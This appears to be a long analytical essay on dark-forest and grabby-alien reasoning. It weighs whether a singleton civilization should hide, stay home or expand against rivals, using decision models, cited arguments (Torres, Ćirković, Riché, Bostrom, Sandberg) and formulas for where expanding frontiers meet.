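In one of Dam's examples, a neighbour is certain to keep attacking, and each attack has a 99 per cent chance of success. A civilization that strikes this neighbour can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of the next three periods, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. Even in this case, striking is sure to be the better choice only if the chance that someone unseen will act is at most 44.5 per cent. If the civilization looks about two hundred periods ahead, that limit falls to 4 per cent.

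The second figure understates the case for striking. It depends on the possibility that unseen helpers could make the civilization almost certain to survive, but only if it had not struck. If unseen civilizations never help, the limit stays at about 47 per cent over both periods. The limit also rises if they are too far away to respond soon. For example, when the civilization looks seven periods ahead, the limit rises from 40 to 77 per cent as the earliest possible response moves from the first later period to the fifth.

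Dam's result applies equally to advice not to strike, so it isn't an argument for restraint. An attack could even help the attacker by revealing it to a weak enemy. A stronger enemy that expects the weak one to attack first may then use its only weapon elsewhere. In one example, this raises the attacker's expected survival from 1.97 to 4.87 of seven periods. But Dam allows for every possible belief about unseen civilizations, including very strange ones, so someone who agrees with Korhonen that witnesses would mostly punish attackers can still conclude that striking first is unwise.

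### Testing the premises

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, conclude from Earth's long survival that visible signs of life are not enough to trigger an attack. This is a problem for dark forest reasoning, because a hunter who feared being overtaken should destroy living planets before they develop technology and become more dangerous. Although observers can only exist on a planet that survived, Earth's history is still evidence against hunters who destroy all the life they find.

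Lane suggests in *Self-Preservation and Information* that an advanced civilization might delay destroying a planet with life because the planet is a valuable source of knowledge. The civilization might study it with hidden probes and destroy it only when its inhabitants' technology became dangerous. This fits Earth's history, but it removes most of the reason for humanity to hide, since the probes would already be here.

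The premise about being overtaken is most plausible for young civilizations. If technology approaches a limit within a few million years, as Hanson guesses, an older civilization has little to fear from a newcomer's inventions. Lane replies that no civilization could be certain its physics was complete. That is true, but an older civilization would still have to weigh the small chance of being overtaken against the chance of starting an unnecessary war.

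People travelling at almost the speed of light would have more reason to worry. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a ship so fast that a year in the galaxy passes in less than an hour on board. Liu's three hundred years of progress would take less than two weeks for the crew. The paper argues that this gives a civilization travelling this fast a strong motive to hide or to destroy possible enemies in advance. But the ship would be hard to hit, because after a light-year of travel, a signal it sent at departure would arrive only 0.15 seconds before it did.

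Scarcity is also a weaker motive for attacking inhabited systems than the argument suggests. Korhonen points out that a civilization able to cross interstellar space must already be good at recycling and living on local energy. It could usually get what it needed more safely from empty systems. Civilizations that keep expanding would still compete, since they would eventually run out of unclaimed space, but they would compete for territory rather than attack a civilization because it had revealed its location.

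The hypothesis has particular trouble explaining why the whole sky is quiet. Lane argues that if even one civilization in the galaxy believes in the dark forest, all the others live in one whether they believe in it or not. A single hunter could make its surroundings dangerous, but to keep the sky quiet, hunters would have to stop every civilization that expanded openly, in every galaxy where astronomers could have seen one. The grabby aliens model also predicts an empty sky if expansion is fast, so an empty sky is not evidence for hunters in particular.

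Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested a reason to attack expanding civilizations specifically. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) describes their reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued in 1981 that extraterrestrial life does not exist. They expected intelligent species to recognize the danger of uncontrolled growth, limit their own growth and try to destroy any life that didn't do the same. But the enforcers would need weapons close enough to stop an expansion while it was small, so to do this throughout a galaxy they would have to spread through it themselves.

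### What hiding would require of a singleton

A singleton that accepted dark forest reasoning would have to keep everyone under its authority silent, since a single transmitter could reveal them all. *Identifying optimal decision making strategies and determining effective messaging* lists two projects, Cosmic Call and Lone Signal, that have already sent messages to nearby stars. A singleton could stop further transmissions, but it could not recall those signals or hide the oxygen that has long been visible in Earth's atmosphere.

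The Planetary Society's *Space Policy Edition* (2023) raised the possibility of camouflaging Earth's technosignatures, the signs of technology that astronomers elsewhere could detect. Its guest, the astronomer Jacob Haqq-Misra, argued that nobody can know in advance whether contact would be good or bad. That uncertainty is a reason to wait before broadcasting, because a broadcast can't be undone. It isn't enough to justify permanent silence, which would also rule out any benefits of contact.

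Hiding would get harder as the population spread. Suppose there are 1,000 independent settlements, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per century of sending a signal that reveals them all. The chance that all of them stay silent is about 37 per cent over one century and about 0.005 per cent over ten. Voluntary agreements would therefore probably fail. A singleton would have to monitor transmitters indefinitely, or build every settlement so that it could never transmit.

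A singleton that wanted to hide would also need to control launches. According to Korhonen, a one-tonne spacecraft at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of the world's nuclear weapons. He imagines a human probe that flies through an apparently empty system and accidentally damages a civilization hiding there. The victims might feel forced to strike back. If the probe could copy itself, every copy would have to obey the same rules about where to go and what to emit, long after its makers could no longer correct it.

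Even with perfect obedience, energy use could reveal a civilization. Dam assumes that anything capable of storing knowledge and acting on it takes up space and is never completely cold, so it is detectable in principle. A hidden civilization would have to use little energy or spread its heat very thinly. It could not openly use billions of stars, so staying hidden permanently would mean giving up most of the reachable universe's value.

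Hiding would not protect against a rival that took every star system it reached. *"First in, last out"* compares such a civilization to a construction crew that destroys an anthill without noticing it. The civilization would reach Earth because Earth was in the way, whether or not anyone had sent a signal. Silence helps only against civilizations that attack what they detect but leave undetected systems alone.

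### Spreading out as protection

Turchin and Denkenberger reach the opposite conclusion about safety. They think the most rational strategy for any civilization is to send self-replicating probes in every direction as fast as possible. They also argue that destroying one neighbour makes little sense, since having one close enough to attack implies there are many others. A civilization that had spread through much of its galaxy would no longer be a single target and would already have used material that an arriving rival needed.

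Lane objects that an empire of 100 planets is 100 times as visible as one planet, and therefore more vulnerable. Finding one colony could reveal the others, and colonies that grew apart might start their own dark forest. But a more visible empire is not necessarily easier to destroy. If each of 100 colonies had an independent 5 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all of them would be destroyed would be only about 0.6 per cent. That chance would be much higher if they all shared a weakness, such as a common design that one weapon could disable. Lane's worry about colonies attacking one another is more serious, though a singleton might prevent such attacks by giving all the colonies the same rules before they left.

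The delay that makes a strike unreliable also protects a civilization that expands quickly. Suppose an attacker 100 light-years away responds to the first launch with weapons that travel at the speed of light. The attacker sees the launch after 100 years, and the strike reaches the Solar System after 200. If the frontier moves at half the speed of light, it is by then 100 light-years out in every direction and has just reached the attacker's home. Even if the strike destroyed the Solar System, the civilization would survive elsewhere.

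Whether hiding is better than spreading out therefore depends on whether a single strike can wipe out its target, as Liu's argument implicitly assumes. If it can, visibility is extremely dangerous and hiding makes sense. If some settlements are likely to survive, an attack mainly creates enemies, and each new settlement makes an attack less likely to succeed.

Which is true may change over time. A civilization that needs *T* years from becoming visible to becoming too scattered to destroy can be destroyed only by attackers within *T*/2 light-years. For humanity, that distance is again about 600 light-years if dispersing takes another thousand years. Roughly a hundred civilizations would be that close if the Milky Way had a million spread evenly, but there would almost certainly be none if there were only one expanding civilization per million galaxies.

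A singleton worried about nearby hunters could keep quiet while it built scattered, well-hidden settlements around the Sun, and then launch in many directions at once. This would require strict control, but only for perhaps a thousand years. It would not protect the singleton from a large rival later, and it would help little if hunters already had probes in the Solar System.

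## What rivals would limit whatever a singleton chose

A singleton could order everyone on Earth to stay silent, to launch at once or never to launch at all. None of these orders would change what has already begun on other planets. The argument that rivals would limit a singleton under any policy has four steps:

1. Whether a civilization arises on another planet does not depend on what Earth's singleton decides.
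2. At least one expanding civilization arises close enough to claim space that the singleton could reach.
3. The singleton cannot get there in time to stop it.
4. The singleton cannot take the space back later.

If all four are true, the singleton cannot get all the space it could reach in an otherwise empty universe, whatever policy it chooses. One rival near the edge of that space would take a small part of it, while rivals on every side could take nearly all of it.

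### Where sceptics disagree

Most sceptics, including Ord, doubt that any rival is within reach. If they are right and humanity is alone, only physics limits the singleton.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), the astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that alien life either exists or doesn't, whatever humans think about the ethics of settling space. This is true of civilizations that have already begun, but a singleton could influence whether later ones arise. A singleton's frontier of settlement, moving at 90 per cent of light speed, would reach a planet 500 million light-years away in a little under 600 million years. If a civilization would otherwise have arisen there in a billion years, the settlers would arrive first and could decide whether that civilization ever arose.

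This could matter a great deal, because most rivals may not have begun yet. In the slower of the two detailed cases Hanson and colleagues report, three-quarters of grabby civilizations arise at least 1.5 billion years from now. The argument therefore works only if some rival within reach starts before the singleton's frontier arrives. But even light takes more than ten billion years to cover half the radius of the reachable universe. A singleton could keep the whole reachable universe only if nobody else began to expand for at least that long.

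Some decision theorists would object to the first step for another reason. Evidential decision theory holds that people should treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. If civilizations much like humanity face the same decision, humanity's choice to stay home is evidence that some of them will too. But it isn't evidence that a rival that reasons differently will stay home, and one such rival is enough for the argument.

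The last step might fail if war between galaxies favours the attacker, since a strong singleton could then conquer what it failed to settle. But a strong rival could also conquer the singleton's territory, so this makes the outcome less certain without making it better on average.

### Three policies compared

The singleton's choice still affects how much space it gets, how safe it is and where its laws apply. Suppose rivals one billion light-years away in every direction start expanding today at 90 per cent of light speed. The singleton can stay in the Solar System. It can expand at 10 per cent of light speed, stopping to check that each settlement follows the founding rules before that settlement sends anyone farther. Or it can expand at once, as fast as its rivals.

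| | Stay home | Expand slowly under control | Expand at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space it gets if nobody else exists | One planetary system | 0.1% of the reachable universe | 73% of the reachable universe |
| Space it gets with these rivals | One planetary system, if they leave it alone | About 8,000 galaxies | About a million galaxies |
| Years until it meets a rival | 1.2 billion | 1 billion | 0.6 billion |
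| Main danger | One disaster or attack could end everything | A larger neighbour | Settlements that nobody can correct |
| Where its prohibitions apply | The Solar System | Its territory, with checks along the way | Its territory, if the rules it sent with the settlers hold |

The numbers of galaxies follow from where the frontiers meet. Two equally fast civilizations meet halfway, 500 million light-years from Earth. A rival nine times as fast covers nine-tenths of the distance, so the slower singleton gets only 100 million light-years in each direction. The numbers include the many small galaxies that Hanson and colleagues count.

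Even under the fastest policy, the singleton would hold only about a million galaxies, or about 1/20,000 of the space it would have without rivals. No choice of speed or date could recover most of the lost space, because nothing can travel much faster than 90 per cent of light speed.

None of the policies is safest against every danger. Staying home prevents wars between colonies, but a single catastrophe could kill everyone. Expanding at once soon removes that risk, but a mistake in the founding rules would spread with the settlers. Slow expansion gives the singleton a chance to find such mistakes while only a few settlements have them. However, it then meets its rivals with less than a hundredth of their territory, which would be a serious disadvantage unless war strongly favours the defender.

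### What a prohibition would cover

A singleton might expand mainly to forbid something, but its prohibition would bind only its own citizens and settlers. How much good the prohibition would do depends on whether the harm spreads beyond where it starts.

Suppose ten civilizations, including the singleton, share the reachable universe equally, and each would create the same amount of suffering in its territory. If the singleton forbids this and everyone under its authority obeys, it prevents a tenth of the suffering. If it stays home instead, its neighbours will divide its tenth, and its prohibition will prevent almost none. A singleton that can enforce its laws therefore prevents more of this kind of harm the more space it holds.

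The result is different for a harm that spreads. Suppose that vacuum decay is possible, that each of the ten civilizations has an independent 10 per cent chance of setting it off, and that all of them are close enough for it to reach the others. The chance that at least one sets it off is about 65 per cent. If the singleton enforces a perfect ban, or stays home and never runs the experiment, the chance is still about 61 per cent, because the other nine could still set off the decay.

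Staying home could remove the whole risk if humanity is alone, as Stone assumes in his case against interstellar settlement, but it removes very little of the risk if there are nine rivals.

### Torres and Ćirković on whether to stay home

The best-known argument that settling space would make humanity less safe also assumes that nobody else is there. Torres, a philosopher who works on existential risk, made it in a paper in *Futures* and a 2018 essay in *Nautilus*. In Torres's view, settlers on different planets would evolve apart and change their own bodies and minds with technology. Their languages, religions and governments would also diverge. Eventually they would understand one another so poorly that trust would break down.

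The singleton and its rivals would then face what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which each side's defences look to the other like preparations to attack. The dilemma is related to the Hobbesian trap but develops more slowly.

On Earth, governments keep such fears under control by punishing violence. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called such a power a Leviathan. Torres argues that no government could do this across the stars, because help would take decades or longer to arrive. Torres also argues that deterrence would fail, because a victim with thousands of possible enemies might never learn who had attacked. Torres concludes that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely.

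A singleton might avoid this problem if it were a shared code rather than a central government. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post about the *Futures* paper, notes that some small societies have kept order through social norms and informal hierarchies, without a state. Settlers who carried the same rules and couldn't easily change them would have less reason to fear one another. But this would require stopping the divergence that Torres expects, and nobody has shown how to do that over millions of years.

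Ćirković rejects most of the argument. He thinks descendants who design their own minds would leave behind the aggression that natural selection gave humans. He also argues that people will become just as diverse if they stay on Earth, where enemies can reach one another much more easily. If diversity led to war, the same reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth, by force if necessary, and he finds that conclusion repugnant. In a footnote he adds that all realistic singletons may be repugnant for the same reason.

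Ćirković's last objection is that Torres ignores aliens. If humanity gives up settling space, it leaves everything to any civilization that doesn't, and he notes that such a civilization might also be better at causing suffering. He also argues that if civilizations in space always fight, some alien faction would eventually find Earth an easy target and destroy or enslave the people on it. If they don't, he says, Torres is wrong about war, and humanity would survive in something like a nature reserve when it could have settled the galaxy peacefully.

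The safety part of this reply is weak if contact is a billion years away. Ćirković himself calls it irresponsible to cite an intergalactic war that far in the future as a reason not to settle space. An alien attack on a humanity that stayed home would be about as remote, so anyone who dismisses the war for that reason should dismiss the attack too. Earth will also probably be uninhabitable by then. Torres accepts that humanity will eventually have to leave, and asks only that people stop assuming space is safer.

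The dates matter because the wars Torres fears could begin within centuries of the first interstellar colonies. Someone who cares equally about all future times would compare probabilities instead. Suppose a rival has a 15 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 50 per cent chance of destroying a civilization that had stayed home. The risk from rivals is then 7.5 per cent, and staying home is safer if wars between colonies are more likely than that to kill everyone. If a rival is almost certain to arrive, the risk is about 50 per cent, and staying home looks much worse.

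The part about resources does not depend on an early meeting. Galaxies will remain usable for many billions of years, and a civilization that settles one a billion years from now will probably keep it, so a singleton that decided to stay home permanently would give those galaxies away. This objection is much weaker against *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), a book that its author, a philosopher posting as Caleb, summarizes on the Effective Altruism Forum. The book asks people to refrain from irreversible steps, such as sending out self-replicating probes or founding colonies that can expand on their own, until someone has demonstrated reliable safeguards against suffering. A singleton could follow this advice for thousands of years and still settle most of the space it otherwise would have.

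Ćirković's point about resources also assumes that giving galaxies to someone else is a loss.

### How much others would use

Suppose an average galaxy would produce value *b* if the singleton used it and value *a* if a rival did, both measured by whatever standard is correct. If rivals would take every galaxy the singleton leaves, the singleton adds *b* − *a* by taking one, which is negative if a rival would use the galaxy better. If rivals would take only a fraction *f* of these galaxies and the rest would stay empty, the singleton adds *b* − *fa* on average.

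Maxime Riché's *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025) has the most detailed estimate of *f*. It estimates how much of the space that Earth's descendants could settle would go to others if those descendants never expanded. Riché's best guess is 84 per cent or more, based on Cook's 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Finnveden's 2019 model gives a more conservative 64 per cent. In that model, Earth's descendants get about 5 per cent of the reachable universe on average, and 36 per cent of that share would have stayed empty without them.

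Riché starts with a range of possible densities of space-faring civilizations and a probability for each. For each density, he considers how much of humanity's share others would eventually take. He then averages the results, giving more weight to universes in which humanity's choice affects more resources. He got the 84 per cent by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs, so the figure is less precise than it looks.

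The result depends mostly on which resources one counts as affected by a choice. Under causal decision theory, one counts only what the choice causes, while under evidential decision theory one also counts what exact copies of the chooser do. Including the copies gives more weight to universes where civilizations are common.

An example with two equally probable universes shows how much this matters. In one, humanity is alone, and any space it leaves stays empty. The other has ten times as many copies of humanity. Each copy could get only half as much space, and rivals would take 90 per cent of that space if humanity stayed home. Causal decision theory gives the universes weights of 1 and 0.5, so the average *f* is 30 per cent. Counting the copies changes the weights to 1 and 5, which raises the average to 75 per cent.

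Riché reports that the hypothesis that others would take most of the space is mostly incorrect under causal decision theory. The figure is then at most 50 per cent with Cook's results and at most 1 per cent with Finnveden's. The 84 per cent is therefore a guide to how to act if one's choice also counts for one's copies, not the probability that aliens will take the galaxies that humanity leaves.

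He suggests that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should mostly follow the evidential one, because it implies that far more is at stake. He admits that this argument isn't fully rigorous. Worryingly, the same reasoning could favor any theory that implies enough copies exist.

Other considerations would change the figure less. If humans died out, another species might develop a civilization in the one or two billion years that Earth stays habitable, and then most of the loss would be a delay. Resources also decay, because stars burn out before later arrivals can use them. Riché guesses that this decay would remove about 6 per cent of the resources on average, which lowers the figure from 84 per cent to 79.

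His estimate is about human extinction, but a singleton that never expands would have the same effect on how distant galaxies are used. The table shows what the singleton would add per galaxy by expanding, for several made-up values.

| How rivals would use a galaxy | *b* | *a* | Added value if rivals take everything | Added value if they take 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They make nothing of it | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
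| Slightly worse than the singleton | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Equally well | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Better | 10 | 15 | −5 | −2.6 |
| Both do harm, rivals more | −2 | −10 | 8 | 6.4 |

The last two rows show that a good singleton can do harm by expanding if it displaces a better civilization, and that a harmful one can do good by displacing a worse one.

If rivals would use space equally well, the usual reason for getting humanity into space is 84 per cent weaker, but the reason for improving what humanity does there remains. Raising *b* from 10 to 11 adds one unit of value for every galaxy the singleton settles, whatever *f* is. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to Riché's series, concludes that in this case people who care about the distant future should worry less about extinction and more about the values of any civilization that expands.

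### Whether the replacement would be worse

Wiblin thinks whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a few million years of settlement could determine how nearly all of the universe's resources get used. He then asks whether humans are better than the "random background replacement civilisation" that might come along later, and answers that it depends on factors such as wisdom, moral values and the ability to avoid tyranny. A singleton could influence several of these before it launched anything.

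Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that a civilization that replaced humanity's would probably be worse. What people would want after careful reflection depends partly on human brains and culture, so a civilization descended from humans is more likely to produce it than one descended from anything else. This is a good argument for someone who thinks values are only preferences, but a weaker one for someone who thinks there are moral facts that any intelligent species could discover.

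Brian Tomasik, who works on reducing suffering, gives a different reason in a passage that *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes. Humans seem more compassionate than most other animals, so a randomly chosen species would probably be less compassionate than we are, though bonobos might be more so. But he also thinks a human civilization might create more minds like ours, and so more of what we would recognize as suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted in the post, adds factory farming and genocide to the evidence against humans and notes that everyone is arguing from a single example.

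The value of *b* could be negative. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks settling space would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it, even if human values guided the process. He still doesn't recommend trying to prevent settlement. He thinks people who share his concern should let others pursue expansion in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. A singleton could write this bargain into its founding rules.

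Jim Buhler thinks research could improve on these guesses. In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* (2023), he argues that aliens' values affect whether a meeting would lead to cooperation or conflict, and whether their use of space would be better or worse than ours. Their values also affect what humanity should concentrate on, since there is more reason to work on something valuable if other civilizations would neglect it. He says predicting these values is no harder than modelling how aliens spread, which people already do. Biologists have also begun to ask which traits evolution would produce on any planet.

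The comparison with models of expansion seems too generous, because those models require little more than the speed of light, the age of the universe and a few assumptions about when civilizations begin. Values depend on history, and a civilization able to redesign its own minds may have kept little of what evolution gave it. A commenter on Buhler's post raises the more practical objection that any superintelligent descendants of humanity who met aliens would be much better than we are at predicting what those aliens wanted. That is a good reason to leave the details of a meeting to those descendants, but people will have to decide long before then whether to expand and how much to spend on preventing extinction.

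Someone who can't tell human and alien values apart might set *a* equal to *b*. One critic finds this arbitrary because human effort could raise or lower the value of Earth's future, so it isn't clear which of the possible values to assign to aliens. Riché replies that this hardly matters while people have very little influence on the distant future, but he concedes that it could matter for whoever chooses the moral values of the first superintelligence. It would matter just as much for a singleton, which should not assume that its own future will be average. It could compare the best future it could reliably bring about with a guess about what the average rival would bring about, and expand only if its own future looked better.

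### Bargaining at a border

An agreement can also make a rival's territory more valuable to a singleton. Suppose the rival plans to run simulations full of suffering. It would give them up for anything over 1,000 galaxies, and the singleton would give up to 10,000 galaxies to prevent them. Both sides would gain from a trade anywhere between those amounts, and a war would probably leave each of them worse off.

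Such bargains are easier to reach if neither side wants as much space as possible whatever the risk. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) describes human values as quite "resource-satiable", meaning that a modest amount of resources would satisfy most of them. He thinks people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. If rivals took some of the galaxies that a singleton with such values could have used, it would lose a smaller share of what it values than of the galaxies. It could therefore give up a large part of its claim to secure the rest.

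Checking that the other side keeps an agreement is the harder problem. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a critical essay on Bostrom's idea, suggests that agreements between civilizations may cover only what each can verify where their territories meet. Either side could see whether the other had moved the border or gathered ships near it. But news from the centre of a territory 500 million light-years in radius takes 500 million years to reach the edge, and the owner could hide what happens at the centre for much longer.

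The singleton could ask to station inspectors throughout the rival's territory, but inspectors able to watch every computer would also make good spies or weapons. It could also offer rewards for ending suffering, but if it is known to do this, a neighbour may threaten to cause suffering in order to collect. Agreements about borders and armaments are therefore the most likely to last. A universal prohibition is much harder to obtain by treaty, because the forbidden acts could take place anywhere.

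Long delays also make it hard to build trust through repeated dealings. On Earth, countries can start with a small agreement and extend it if the other side behaves well. If two civilizations' centres are a billion light-years apart, a question sent from one centre to the other takes two billion years to get an answer. The civilizations would have to let their settlements near the border negotiate, or decide most of their policy in advance.

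### What a newcomer might owe to older powers

These bargains assume that both sides start with an equal right to what they hold. But Bostrom suggests that a young civilization may owe something to older ones before it negotiates with anybody. In a paper about what kind of superintelligent AI humanity should build, he uses the name "cosmic host" for any beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. These could be very advanced civilizations, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods.

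Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists and may have developed norms, as countries have developed the laws of war. The host might care what happens in regions it doesn't control, and a newcomer could have prudential and moral reasons to respect its wishes. The prudential reason is that powerful beings may treat a civilization according to how it behaves. To explain the moral reason, he compares humanity to a guest who follows the house rules, or an immigrant who obeys laws she had no part in making. He also thinks much older minds would probably know more about morality than we do, if there is anything to know.

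A civilization that accepted this would aim to be a good cosmic citizen. It could use some of its resources for its own purposes but would cooperate with others and not insist on its own idea of a fair division. Bostrom lists several ways influence over the norms might be divided. A singleton with a million galaxies beside an older civilization with nine million would have half the votes if each civilization got one, a tenth if votes were allotted by available energy, and perhaps less than that if older civilizations got more. He says humanity shouldn't simply pick the rule it likes best.

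A host could exist without the singleton having any rivals. One of Bostrom's main reasons for believing in a host is that the universe may be infinite, in which case advanced civilizations almost certainly exist somewhere. Nearly all of them would be too far away ever to take a galaxy from a singleton or punish it. He calls it very far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains any. A host beyond reach could influence a singleton only if the singleton chose to consider what distant minds would want, perhaps in the hope that they were doing the same for it. This would limit what the singleton should do without reducing the space it could take.

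It is also unclear what the norms would require. *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists the assumptions behind them, including that advanced civilizations are rational, can coordinate over great distances and have stable preferences that others can discover. If any of these is false, a singleton that wanted to obey would have no definite norms to follow. Hosts with opposite preferences could also exist in different places, so deferring to one might offend another.

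The essay distinguishes a norm, which lasts because several parties expect one another to comply, from a rule that one party can impose with almost no effort. If an older neighbour were powerful enough to impose any rule it liked, the singleton would have a strong prudential reason to obey but less of a moral one. The distinction would also apply if the singleton were the older power. It might then meet civilizations that had only just begun to expand, and could, without asking them, take the space they were about to settle.

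## Whether rivals are a reason to expand sooner or faster

If rivals will take whatever space a singleton leaves, it seems the singleton should hurry. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, a blog post about the grabby aliens model, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021) concludes that "the sooner we get started the better". He compares humanity to Bill Gates in 1975, with a huge opportunity in the software industry and competitors on the way. Aaronson thinks competitors are probably out there already, although their light hasn't reached us. Humanity might have only a few hundred million years left to determine its own future in space.

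Hanson draws a calmer conclusion from the same model. In his blog post *What Is At Stake?*, he writes that we have maybe a billion years to improve humanity's influence on the universe, so we can "relax a bit".

Their disagreement is partly about tone, since a delay can be harmful without being very harmful. Starting sooner also has a different effect from travelling faster. At half the speed of light, launching a year earlier puts the frontier half a light-year farther out, and this lead never grows. A higher speed adds to the lead every year, possibly for billions of years.

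### Where two frontiers meet

In a model where space isn't expanding, two civilizations are a distance *d* apart. The rival starts expanding now, and its frontier moves at speed *v*₂. The singleton launches after a delay of *T* years, and its frontier then moves at speed *v*₁. Each civilization keeps whatever it reaches first, as it would if war strongly favoured the defender.

After *t* years, the rival has covered a distance *v*₂*t* and the singleton has covered *v*₁(*t* − *T*). The frontiers meet when these distances add up to *d*, which happens at

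*t* = (*d* + *v*₁*T*)/(*v*₁ + *v*₂).

Putting this time into *v*₁(*t* − *T*) gives the singleton's reach in the rival's direction:

*v*₁(*d* − *v*₂*T*)/(*v*₁ + *v*₂).

If a singleton and a rival a billion light-years away both start expanding now at half the speed of light, they meet after each has expanded 500 million light-years. If the singleton waits a million years, it expands 499.75 million light-years, a loss of 0.05 per cent. It would lose everything only if it waited two billion years, when the rival would reach Earth.

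Speed has a much larger effect. At 60 per cent of light speed, a singleton that launched now would reach about 545 million light-years. It could wait about 167 million years for the faster ships and still reach the original 500 million light-years.

If the rival has already started, *d* is the remaining gap between its frontier and Earth. The singleton's reach is then smaller, and the same delay removes a larger share of it. When both speeds are equal, the share lost is *T*/(2*t*₀), where *t*₀ is the time until the frontiers would meet if the singleton launched now. This formula doesn't require knowing where the rival is or when it began. If the meeting is 300 million years away, roughly what Aaronson has in mind, a million-year delay reduces the reach by 0.17 per cent. In one of the two detailed cases that Hanson and colleagues report, one civilization in a hundred meets a neighbour within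 about 19 million years. A million-year delay would reduce that civilization's reach by 2.6 per cent.

This model leaves out the expansion of space, but for short delays the correction is easy. Ord explains that we can treat expanding space as almost static if we use comoving distances and measure time by how far light travels between galaxies. In these units, only 16.5 billion "years" remain, even if the universe lasts forever. Two civilizations that start today and expand at half the speed of light will therefore never meet if they are more than 16.5 billion light-years apart.

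The model also has only one rival. If equal rivals surrounded the singleton at the same distance in every direction, its territory would be proportional to the cube of its reach, so a million-year delay would reduce that territory by 0.15 per cent. Real rivals would start at different times and places, and their frontiers might speed up or slow down. These complications change the size of the loss, but a million years is still short compared with the time before most rivals meet the singleton.

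### Waiting for faster ships

In his report on space races, Sandberg gives a rule for when a later ship arrives first. Over a distance *L*, it is worth waiting for a faster ship if the delay is shorter than

*L*(1/*v* − 1/*w*),

where *v* is the speed available now and *w* the speed available later. The break-even delay in the border example follows from the same rule when *L* is the 500 million light-years to the original border.

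Increasing a ship's speed from 50 to 51 per cent of light speed saves 39 million years on a trip to a target a billion light-years away, but only about two months on a trip to a star four light-years away. A singleton should therefore settle nearby stars with the ships it has and delay launches to distant galaxies while propulsion is improving.

Sending slow ships to those galaxies in the meantime would achieve little. If ships at 60 per cent of light speed leave 10,000 years after ships at 50 per cent, the faster ships overtake the slower ones about 30,000 light-years from Earth, which is less than the width of the Milky Way.

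Rivals make waiting less attractive. If nobody else existed, a singleton could wait about three billion years to raise its speed from 50 to 60 per cent of light speed before cosmic expansion cancelled the benefit. The rival a billion light-years away reduces this to 167 million years. It increases the reach lost to each year of delay, and it also reduces the benefit of speed, because the singleton's frontier no longer travels as far. A 1 per cent increase in speed extends the singleton's reach by 1 per cent if there are no rivals, but by only about half a per cent if there is an equally fast one.

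Olson found a similar effect in his 2015 model when he compared ways of expanding. A civilization that both moves faster and uses new resources sooner than another always ends up with more space on average. If one moves faster but the other uses resources sooner, their relative success can change as the universe fills. In one example, a common type of civilization moves at 1 per cent of light speed and uses resources immediately, while a much rarer type moves at half the speed of light but takes 100 million years to use what it reaches. Their relative success changes by a factor of two as space becomes crowded, because the delay matters more when less room is left.

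The benefit of waiting also ends once technology stops improving. If that takes about 10 million years, the figure Aaronson gives for Hanson's model, even waiting for the best possible ships would reduce the singleton's reach by only about half a per cent in the border example. After that, launching earlier would be the only way left to gain territory against a rival whose technology had reached the same limit.

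### Gathering resources on the way

A civilization may be able to launch early and still reach high speed. Sandberg imagines two groups racing to a destination 200 light-years away. The richer group uses 80 per cent of the resources of a solar system and arrives in 240 years at 83 per cent of light speed. The poorer one can reach only 55 per cent of light speed and would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby space and uses the resources there to launch faster ships, it can arrive after 214 years. It wins only if it spends between seven and 40 years gathering those resources.

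The poorer group wins by 26 years only because the example ignores how long it takes to turn new territory into launch energy. If that took about 40 years, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimated earlier, the poorer group would lose. But over millions of light-years, 40 years is negligible and the strategy works much better. Sandberg points out that the richer group could have done the same, so the example is an argument for every civilization to settle nearby space first, even without competitors.

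The region needed for this is small by cosmic standards. The energy available grows with the region's volume, so the radius needed grows only with the cube root of the energy. Sandberg considers ships so fast that each carries about 100 million times its rest-mass energy. Launching them would take a region with only 464 times the radius needed for ships at 87 per cent of light speed. The Solar System alone has enough resources to launch the slower ships. Dust and radiation would probably limit the speed long before the singleton ran out of energy.

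### When a rival is already visible

The border formula shows what would happen if astronomers found a rival tomorrow. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2017) considers a young civilization that sees another one beginning to expand and immediately starts expanding at the same speed. Both want as much space as possible, and neither fights the other or shares territory.

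If a rival starts *d* light-years away and expands at a fraction *v* of light speed, its frontier has already covered *vd* light-years by the time the newcomer sees it start, ignoring cosmic expansion. If the newcomer then expands immediately at the same speed, it gets half of the remaining gap, or (1 − *v*)*d*/2. That is a quarter of the original distance at half the speed of light, and half of 1 per cent of it at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

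The newcomer can still expand in other directions. Every point on the border is farther from the rival's home than from the newcomer's by the distance the rival had expanded when the newcomer set out. The border is therefore a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the newcomer and opens away from the rival. Far from home, the bowl is almost a cone, which is narrower when both civilizations expand faster.

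The table applies Olson's formula for the newcomer's territory, which includes cosmic expansion, to a rival three billion light-years away.

| Speed of both civilizations | Share of its territory without a rival that the newcomer keeps | Territory as a share of the volume reachable at light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of light speed | 55% | 1.5% |
| 50% of light speed | 35% | 4.4% |
| 75% of light speed | 16% | 6.9% |
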